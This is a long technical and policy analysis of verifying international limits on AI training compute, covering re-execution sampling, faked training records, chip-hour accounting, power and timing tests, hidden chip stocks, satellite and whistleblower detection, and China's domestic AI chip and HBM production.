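Random checks of segments follow the same arithmetic as random inspections of seals. If a fraction p of the declared segments is false, the chance that n random checks miss all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% false and 300 checks, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the Verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment if re-execution always exposes them. At other rates, the same confidence requires roughly 3/p checks.

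The number of checks needed to find a violation that takes up a given share of the work doesn't depend on the size of the site, so sampling takes little effort. But a cap on FLOP is a fixed amount, so a violation can take up a smaller share of the work at a bigger site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the work is the output of 1,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. A violation using 0.1% of the work would reach that cap in four months, and finding it would require about 3,000 checks. At a site with a million chips, the same violation would be 0.01% of the work and require about 30,000 checks.

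A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the trusted cluster. Such a proof lets the Prover show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the model. According to Cankaya's overview, one such proof took 803 seconds on a single Nvidia A100 for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the fleet's answers broke the rules. Even then, a fleet answering 17 billion requests a day could produce almost 5 million forbidden answers each day.

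### Inference repeats exactly, but training may not

AI chips round numbers as they add them, and the rounding errors depend on the order of addition. Two runs of the same job can therefore give slightly different results even when nobody is cheating.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the Verifier can repeat inference down to the last bit if it knows the chip model, the software versions, the number format, how the Prover divided the work between chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the Prover has to log one extra number for each pass through the model. Exact repetition failed with some software for compressed models, because it lets parallel parts of a chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

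The Verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the calculations on four kinds of Nvidia chip bit for bit, including a full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters. But this kind of emulation is slow. An expert told Baker and colleagues that it multiplies the cost by around 10,000, so it is practical only for small samples.

There is no equivalent result for large training runs. Shavit expected two repetitions of the same training steps to diverge because of hardware noise, which is why proof-of-learning needs a tolerance. Honest developers fail if the tolerance is too tight, but if it is too loose, a cheater can change the training slightly and still pass.

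A reader of Cankaya's overview objected that each training step depends on the one before, so there is no easy way to spot-check training. Checkpoints largely solve this problem because the Verifier can start from the middle of a run, although each checkpoint may take up terabytes. The same reader warned that making every component of a training system repeatable would be slow and expensive, and would encourage developers to move to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that repeatable results are already normal, at least for inference. The reader accepted this but maintained that training is harder. Cankaya suggested to another reader that verification could begin with inference and rely on audits of finished models until training checks are ready. This leaves a serious gap in verifying a limit on computing, because testing a finished model doesn't show how much computing went into it.

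### Faked transcripts

A cheater could also prepare a false transcript that passes verification. For example, as with on-chip meters, a developer might present one long training run as several short ones below the cap. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random parameters that the Verifier can regenerate from a short code.

Baker and colleagues describe several other tricks:

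- The Prover joins pieces of different runs into one transcript. Only the joins are false, so if a transcript has 10,000 segments and one false join, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding it. The Verifier would instead run a cheap test on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the parameters.
- The declared "training" code ignores the training data and copies in parameters that the Prover calculated earlier.
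- The Prover declares the same job twice, or adds pointless calculations to the code without ever running them. This makes the declared total larger and creates room for secret work.

The Verifier could require the training data to be in random order, which would prevent any trick that depends on arranging the data in a particular order. It could also check that the model has memorised its most recent training data better than older data, as models normally do. But researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they would stop every fake.

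Random ordering also fails when a model generates its own training data during reinforcement learning. The data don't exist before training starts, so the developer can't commit to them or fix their order in advance.

Shavit notes that a state might be willing to use twice the original amount of computing to produce convincing fake records. The Verifier has an advantage because the Prover must commit to its records before it knows which tests they will face. The Verifier can keep some tests secret and apply new ones to old records.

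### Accounting for every chip-hour

To find time that the Prover hasn't declared, the Verifier could divide the declared operations by the number a chip can realistically perform in an hour:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP ÷ (maximum FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful work. Baker and colleagues report values from below 1% to around 90%, with about 50% common in training.

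Suppose a Prover has 10,000 H100s, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and declares 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. This training would take all 7.2 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, but only 5.76 million at 50%. If the Verifier assumes 50% and an honest Prover manages only 40%, a fifth of the chips' time would seem unaccounted for. A Prover that secretly achieves 50% while the Verifier assumes 40% could use the spare time for another 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP that month, which is more than twice the lowest cap in the treaty proposals.

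The Verifier could reduce the problem by helping honest developers reach the utilisation it assumes. That would mean giving a rival technical help, although the Prover could pay for it.

Servers that run a mix of jobs create another loophole. Baker and colleagues imagine one server that can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B in a day, and another that can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The Prover declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, which accounts for a full day on each. By swapping the jobs, it could do the same work in half a day and use the other half for secret work. The Verifier therefore has to reject declarations that use the hardware inefficiently, even though an honest owner might have a good reason for them.

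Non-AI work needs its own checks. Shavit expected that some chips would have to remain exempt until inspectors could distinguish training from jobs such as climate modelling. Baker and colleagues suggest checking simulations the same way as training, by saving checkpoints and repeating parts of the run. Owners could also move non-AI work to ordinary processors.

### What power readings reveal

The energy used per operation varies, which makes it harder to estimate computation from power, even though measuring power seems more direct than assuming a utilisation rate. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* analyses a case in which the Prover controls the number formats, the values in the calculation, the clock speeds and the chips' idle states. The Verifier knows only the total power and has to infer how much went into declared work, secret work and overhead.

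Some variation also has innocent causes. When Meta trained Llama 3, its speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which Baker and colleagues cite to show how temperature affects chips. The Verifier could correct for some of this by measuring temperature. But if measurement error hid 2% of the work at a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days, 10²⁵ in two months and 10²⁷ in 16 years. Compute accounting therefore works much better for a high cap than a low one.

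The pattern of a chip's power use may reveal more about its work than the total. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that power monitoring alone couldn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and that nobody had systematically tested such methods against deliberate evasion. Five months later, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reported distinguishing training, inference and non-AI work on a single Nvidia H200 with 97% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 930 five-second samples of the chip's power draw, at 10 million readings a second, and tested the method on previously unseen models.

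The researchers also made 680 recordings of training that they had tried to disguise as inference, using four strategies. The 97% figure applies to the undisguised samples. Even at that accuracy, continuous monitoring would misclassify about 500 five-second samples per chip per day. Combining samples would remove most random mistakes, but it wouldn't help if the method consistently misreads an unusual program.

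Other studies also test disguised training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings from 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised as something else. The readings come from the chip's ordinary monitoring system, and an owner could falsify them, so the method needs some other protection for its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) avoids relying on the chip's own readings by measuring the current supplied to an H200 with outside sensors.

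Monitoring a whole data centre with a few electricity meters would be cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of repeated training steps in a site's total power use. Its results come from simulated power data, and the method still needs to be tested at a real data centre.

### Timing tests

Monfared and colleagues instead gave the chip itself tasks to perform. They tested four kinds of task on Nvidia T4 and H100 chips. Three were calculations that took longer when the chip was also running a language model, so a late answer suggested that the chip was busy with something else. These tests had to run continuously, which used extra power and slowed legitimate work.

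The fourth test fills part of the chip's memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, requires an answer that depends on that data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. With 60 gigabytes of test data on an H100, this added more than 350 milliseconds, an easily detected delay. The test used almost no extra power.

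However, this test uses up most of the chip's memory, so it is more practical for a chip that is supposed to be idle than for one serving customers. Filling 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes would still leave 20, which could hold a smaller model. The data might also be in a neighbouring server with a very fast connection. According to Cankaya's overview, nobody has yet demonstrated a timing test over a network that can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

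Monfared and colleagues didn't estimate how often their tests would wrongly flag an honest owner or miss a cheater. The timings were clearly separate in their experiments, but the researchers left the choice of a pass mark for later work. A test that looks reliable over a few hundred trials might still produce many false alarms across a million chips.

### Ten false alarms a month

If re-execution wrongly fails one honest segment in 1,000, a Verifier that makes 10,000 checks a month will get about ten false alarms a month, or 120 a year. After each one, the Verifier might have to ask a rival state to reveal more of its secrets.

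If the state falsifies 0.1% of its segments, the same checks will also produce about ten real alarms. The total of 20 would be suspicious, since chance alone would produce that many in only about one month in 300, but the Verifier couldn't tell which ten were real. If the state falsified only 0.01%, there would be one real alarm a month among the ten false ones. Over a year, that would add 12 alarms to the usual 120, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

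Rerunning a failed check helps only if the error happened during the check. If a stray particle flipped a bit during the original job, the mistake is in the record and the segment will fail every time. One wrongly logged software version could make thousands of segments fail together even though no one cheated.

Repeated checks help the Verifier more the longer a state must keep a programme secret. Suppose each month's checks have a 20% chance of exposing the programme, independent of other months. The state then has a 51% chance of avoiding detection for three months but only a 7% chance of avoiding it for a year.

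But the monthly checks may not be independent. Cankaya acknowledges that a state could build a copy of the monitoring system and practise in secret until it found a method that worked reliably. Checks that miss a fake transcript once will probably miss it every month. Detecting the evasion would then require a different kind of check or a leak from somebody involved.

Readers of the overview raised the concern that a state could keep its cheating within the normal rate of false alarms and let the Verifier get used to dismissing alarms. Cankaya proposes measuring the usual causes of errors before the system goes into use and agreeing on a procedure for investigating failures, but leaves that procedure for later. The procedure matters because if an investigation can't tell a fault from a violation, a failed check won't deter a state that has a plausible excuse.

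### What still has to be built

The working parts mostly run on single chips or small models, and the system described in the overview still needs a first prototype. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing network taps and ways to wipe a chip's memory, but the memory work is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues list suitable sensors, tamper-proof server enclosures, trusted clusters and reliable tests for fake code and data as unsolved problems. Precise accounting might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

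Cankaya wants equipment that the parties could install within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the chips it monitors and ideally less than 1%. The parties could also recheck old records as methods improved, so a state that cheated undetected this year might still be caught in five years, but only if the Prover still had to keep its data.

The amount of computing that can safely go unaccounted for will probably shrink over the same period. Baker and colleagues expect outside measurements to work best early in an agreement, when a small undeclared share is still too little to matter. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous model to a tenth, the Verifier's measurements would have to be ten times as precise to give the same protection.

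## How many existing chips could stay hidden?

Power meters, network taps and re-execution work only on chips that the Verifier knows about. When a limit begins, companies and governments will already own millions of AI chips, most of them without a licence lock or tamper-resistant meter. An owner who left some chips out of the first declaration could run them at full speed for as long as they lasted.

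### Who owns the chips, and where are they?

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to specific companies. It attributed 1.12 million to China, without naming the buyers, and the other 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these 4.5 million chips, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

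These figures are labeled as chips but appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide.

"Traced" also overstates what was done, because nobody followed individual chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales and then divides them among buyers, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. For Google's own chips alone, the estimate runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range spans 1.4 million, more than the million chips supposedly unaccounted for. The figures for China also leave out smuggled chips.

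Under a treaty, inspectors could ask for sales records and check them against the chips on site. Baker and colleagues think this could establish who owns many existing chips and where they are, especially if each chip had an identity number that was hard to fake.

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, however. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the world's chips. The share has since risen. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its list of just 96 data centres covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

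Epoch AI, a small research group, searched for data centres mostly using public sources and without the right to enter any building, so governments with inspectors should be able to do better. But Epoch AI mostly looked for the largest sites, which companies often announce. It warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### How small a site can a satellite find?

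Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory might have one of these, but the combination suggests a data centre.

The researchers usually know roughly where to look. For example, a newspaper report led them to search Madison County, Mississippi, for Amazon data centres. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and then recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

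Searching without such a lead is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". They can also expose false statements about a known site. The company building a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced in April 2025 that its steel structures were complete, but images suggest they were still unfinished in August.

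Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing the whole of China once would cost at least $144 million, which a government could afford. The bigger problem is recognising a data centre in the pictures, which depends on its size. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of three sizes. Its last column gives the estimates they cite for how many data centres worldwide have at least that much power.

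| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Data centres this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on a hospital or hotel | No separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The largest of these sites would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it stands out because it has more cooling than is usual for a building that size. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like an ordinary commercial building, and one with 100 has no distinctive outward feature.

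Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence for the 10 MW threshold is a test of a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test sample and missed every one below, but the sample included only four below, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

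The program's success with large sites also doesn't show how often it would mistake another building for a data centre. If it checked a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, inspectors would have to investigate 1,000 buildings that aren't data centres.

Some large sites don't fit the pattern either. Epoch AI says a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Researchers can recognise these buildings because Amazon has built many similar ones, but they couldn't identify a one-off design this way. Epoch AI expects buildings like Amazon's to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

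The 10 MW line will also correspond to more computing if the limit begins later. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year in chips' computing per watt. At that rate, a 10 MW site could hold about 40,000 H100-equivalents after three years.

### What electricity records add

A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Inspectors could search electricity records for such steady use, and might find a site that looked ordinary from above.

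They would also find cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories, which run continuously too. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 MW. A 0.1 MW data centre would be hard to distinguish from millions of businesses with refrigerators or equipment that runs all night.

Electricity records are therefore most useful for checking buildings already identified as suspicious from satellite images. The Verifier can use satellites without anyone's permission, but a state can withhold its electricity records or generate the power for a hidden site itself.

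### When a state is trying to hide

The size limits above assume that the owner isn't deliberately hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state is hiding chips, the Verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They treat the million or so unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. That bound assumes owners declare all the chips already traced to them. A company with 5 million H100-equivalents that left 1% out of its declaration would be hiding 50,000.

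These conclusions are tentative. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment needs more research, and public information doesn't reveal what intelligence agencies can detect.

Scher and Thiergart similarly judged in 2024 that a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would need about 6 MW, roughly as much power as 5,500 American homes. Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 chips, and low-communication training could let them train the same model. The Verifier therefore can't assume that a large hidden stock of chips would be in one large building.

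Satellites and power records can reveal a site only if it is operating or under construction. Stored chips use no electricity and give off no heat, so the Verifier would have to find them through paperwork or people who know about them.

Sensors on the ground can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even in an underground site, but only from nearby. They can help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but are nearly useless for searching a whole country.

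### Could a state put a data centre under the sea?

Commercial underwater data centres already exist, so a state might consider hiding one there. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a model on the seabed. It concludes that a rich state could probably do it, but that hiding the chips on land would be much easier.

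Maintenance is the biggest difficulty. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about one every half hour. Many routine repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a part by hand.

The project would also be far larger than anything yet tried. The underwater data centre in the study would need 150 to 200 MW, while the one Microsoft ran off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 used 0.24 MW.

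Such a site is easiest to detect while the state is building or repairing it. The work needs shipyards that can make large pressure vessels and ships that can lay heavy power cables. Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide are suitable. Satellites can monitor the shipyards, and analysts can combine satellite radar images with ships' tracking signals to identify vessels that have switched off their transponders.

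This surveillance would have to begin before the treaty, because a state might finish the site before the treaty starts. Detecting a working site would be harder, though repair ships would give the Verifier further chances. Teague and colleagues also suggest that the parties agree to host underwater microphones and let robotic vehicles survey the seabed with sonar.

### People who know about the site

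Someone has to buy, install and repair the chips and write the software. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to learn from these people, none of which needs new technology.

A whistleblower programme would invite employees to report violations. Employees could see some of what their employer had told the Verifier, so they would know if it was false. They would also meet the Verifier's staff regularly and in person, which would make it harder for the state to silence them. The programme could accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

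Interviews may reveal a violation even if nobody wants to report it, because a group of people has to tell the same lie convincingly. The parties would agree on a narrow list of questions beforehand to protect legitimate secrets. Baker and colleagues note that a reliable lie detector would make interviews much stronger, but they don't recommend developing one because governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the consent of the state being monitored. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But other countries may find it hard to check an accusation that rests on secret evidence.

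All three methods work best against large projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres.

If each person in a secret project independently had a 1% chance per year of exposing it, a project with 300 people would have about a 95% chance of being exposed within a year. With 30 people, the chance would be 26% within one year and 78% within five. In reality, the chances would not be independent, because a state would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues call the reliability of these methods unclear for that reason.

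Spreading the chips over many sites makes each site harder to detect but may involve more people. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a state that keeps every site below the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. The team has since proposed adding a threshold of 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory per site, the amount in 16 H100s. It estimates that the state would then need five times as many sites, and that secretly training a frontier-scale model would cost nearly twice as much.

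The team expects such a network to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and thinks the state couldn't rely on all those technicians to keep quiet. Inspectors who visited one suspicious site might also find evidence that led them to the rest.

This argument is convincing for a very large training run but less so for a smaller one. In Rahman's simulator, a run equivalent to 10²⁵ FLOP needed only 34 sites over ordinary 100 Mb/s connections. A small, carefully chosen team might be able to maintain even five times as many (170).

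If AI systems do most of the programming and research, a secret project could need even fewer engineers who might report it. Baker and colleagues expect it would still need leaders and people to build and repair the data centres. They suggest states could also require AI systems to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that training from its own systems, but the people who removed it might become whistleblowers.

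### Following chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a Verifier should focus on tracking chips rather than looking for data centres. They give two reasons besides the difficulty of finding small sites.

Most data centres have nothing to do with AI. By one estimate, non-AI work uses more than 80% of data-centre electricity. Inspecting every data centre above 5 MW would mean visiting hundreds or thousands of buildings, including some that handle government secrets, mostly to confirm that they contained no AI chips. By contrast, tracking the supply of new chips requires monitoring fewer than 20 factories.

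The second reason is much stronger for future chips than for existing ones. Inspectors can count a new chip as it leaves the factory, but they have to reconstruct an existing chip's history from records that may be incomplete or false. The dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips is an example.

Suppose sales records show that 20 million chips exist. Inspectors count 19.6 million and confirm that owners have destroyed another 200,000, so 200,000 are missing. If the sales records could be wrong by 1%, the entire shortfall might be a bookkeeping error. The Verifier would know roughly how many chips might be hidden, but not whether any were.

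The Verifier would then need satellites, inspections and human sources to look for the missing chips. Scher and Thiergart accept this and recommend monitoring both chips and data centres. The Verifier could at least use the records to decide which owners to investigate first.

### A guess of 10,000 to 500,000

In a November 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog, Aaron Scher guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under MIRI's proposed treaty, but he stressed that nobody knows the real number. His guess includes chips hidden before the treaty began, and gaming chips and other ordinary hardware gathered and adapted for AI.

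Scher estimates that between 0.05% and 2.3% of the world's stock of chips at the end of 2025 could stay hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about a million chips is higher, but it is based on what researchers could learn from public information, without a treaty. Scher assumes that governments would fear superintelligence enough to accept very intrusive inspections.

Even the top of his range depends on China's cooperation. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers alone have brought more than 500,000 H100-equivalents into China. The Chinese government would have to find and declare many of them.

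Scher expects the hidden stock to shrink because chips break with time and use, and because inspectors would keep finding hidden ones. He knows of no good estimate of how quickly chips fail. A state could make its chips last longer by using them less, but it would get less computing from them.

Until inspectors track new chips, every year of production adds to the number that somebody could hide. If the world's stock doubled before the treaty began and the same share stayed hidden, Scher's range would become 20,000 to 1 million.

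## How many AI chips can China make on its own?

The search for hidden chips can end only if nobody is making new ones outside the rules. Today, such production happens mainly in China. If the US Congress required a licence lock in every AI chip, Nvidia would have to build one, but Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, would not. Huawei's chips are unregulated only in the sense that US rules don't cover them. Under a joint agreement, the Chinese government could require the same lock in them, and inspectors could count them along with other companies' chips.

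### One year's output

Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, and plans to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950s. These figures come from UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Epoch AI also estimates 1.5 million, based on how much memory Huawei could get for each kind of chip. But it expects more than a million 950s: 750,000 of the 950PR, which is for processing users' requests, and 320,000 of the 950DT, which is better suited to training models and generating answers.

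The table converts Epoch AI's estimate into H100-equivalents. Both versions of the 950 perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second in an 8-bit number format, against 1,979 trillion for an H100, so each counts as 0.51. The older Ascend 910C doesn't support that format. It counts here as 0.77, the ratio implied by the figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

| Chip | Memory | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
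|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, which would put China's output at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

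That is more than twice the highest number of chips that Scher guessed might escape monitoring under MIRI's proposal. If all of Huawei's 2026 chips could work together, they would perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in the treaty proposals, in about two weeks, assuming the rate Scher and colleagues use for an H100.

But China did not make all of this on its own. Someone who took apart a 910C found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a front company, and Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on it took effect. Only the 950PRs and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM could be wholly Chinese, together about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That figure assumes the 950PR's memory is Chinese, which Huawei hasn't confirmed.

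### How far behind Nvidia?

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4% of that. Google's chip supply also far exceeds Huawei's. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI.

Estimates of how far Huawei's best chip trails Nvidia's vary. The Wall Street Journal's sources say Nvidia's is about four times as fast. Epoch AI calculates almost seven times, using a 4-bit number format that favours recent chips, and expects about 17 times by 2027. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei will launch two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. But Huawei's first chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, is not due until late 2028.

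The investment research firm Bernstein estimates that China had 14% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2025, and expects it still to be far behind in 2030. The 14% figure is higher than Huawei's share of output, probably because China also uses many foreign chips. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies had supplied only about 904,000 of them, and the rest came from legal imports, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

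Huawei's chips also perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek did use Ascend chips for some of the training of its newer V4 model. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei's announcement doesn't specify whether this was the compute-intensive first stage or the later refinement, which takes less computing power.

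Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, and a system with 8,192 is due this quarter. But CloudMatrix draws nearly four times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. This would help inspectors slightly, since a hidden site full of Ascend chips would need more electricity and cooling than an Nvidia site with the same computing power.

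### Processors without EUV

SMIC, based in Shanghai, is the only Chinese company that mass-produces processors as advanced as the Ascend. It has no EUV machines, so it uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV's shorter wavelength prints finer patterns in fewer steps.

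SMIC gets around this with multiple patterning. It exposes the same layer several times through different masks, and the overlapping patterns form finer lines than a single exposure could print. For the finest layers of its newest process, SMIC probably needs at least four exposures, so each machine spends at least four times as long on that step, according to Cnews.cz's *Čínská čipová technologie sílí*. The process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia's next chip will use.

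More steps also mean more chances for a defect. A simple model gives the share of good chips, called the yield, as

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the chip. Epoch AI supposes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, a processor of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%. This probably explains why Huawei made the 950 smaller. The 910C has two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and on these assumptions their yield would be 18%. The pieces in the 950 are about 400 square millimetres, which raises the yield to 35%.

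Slow production makes shortages harder to fix. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, compared with three months at TSMC for similar processes.

Reports disagree on how many wafers SMIC has for advanced chips, partly because they define "advanced" differently. The Wall Street Journal's figure is about 30,000 a month for all Chinese chipmakers in 2025. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives fewer than 20,000. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated 45,000 at SMIC by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

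Any of these seems to be enough for Huawei. A standard wafer has room for about 140 pieces of 400 square millimetres. At a 35% yield, 49 of them work, enough for 24 chips. Making 1.07 million Ascend 950s would therefore take fewer than 4,000 wafers a month. At half that yield, it would take about 7,000.

However, Huawei also makes phone processors, and other companies want the same production lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the limited capacity of those lines as a more immediate constraint than chip design. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones and that the one real problem is production capacity, especially for advanced processors. He expects the shortage to last through 2028 and to ease considerably within five years.

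China reportedly plans to raise output to more than 500,000 advanced wafers a month by 2030. With today's design and the yield above, a tenth of that output would supply processors for about 14 million Ascend 950s a year, or 7 million H100-equivalents. KrASIA doubts that output can grow so fast while export controls restrict the supply of chipmaking equipment. The processors also need memory to be usable.

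### Memory

HBM is probably the tighter limit at present. Both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI reach that conclusion, and the wafer arithmetic supports them.

China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has a booming business in ordinary memory but has barely started on HBM. Hess (2026) reports in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that it plans to start producing HBM3E, a type South Korean companies have sold since 2024, even though only 20% to 30% of its output works. The South Korean company SK Hynix achieves about 70%. CXMT's samples performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation in tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. People familiar with CXMT say it is three to five years behind the leaders, and an analyst at Counterpoint Research calls its HBM "unproven at scale" in The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts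 small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*.

The HBM shortage has raised prices. Chinese chipmakers buy foreign HBM on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Huawei raised the price of its 950DT chip by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than $37,000. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, which is nearly seven times as fast.

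Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on CXMT, smaller Chinese suppliers and smugglers. Forkast doubts that Huawei could make even a million chips this year without more foreign HBM. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, although CXMT is expanding quickly. Smuggling ten times the domestic supply of HBM would raise this to 11 million, but it would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers it implausible.

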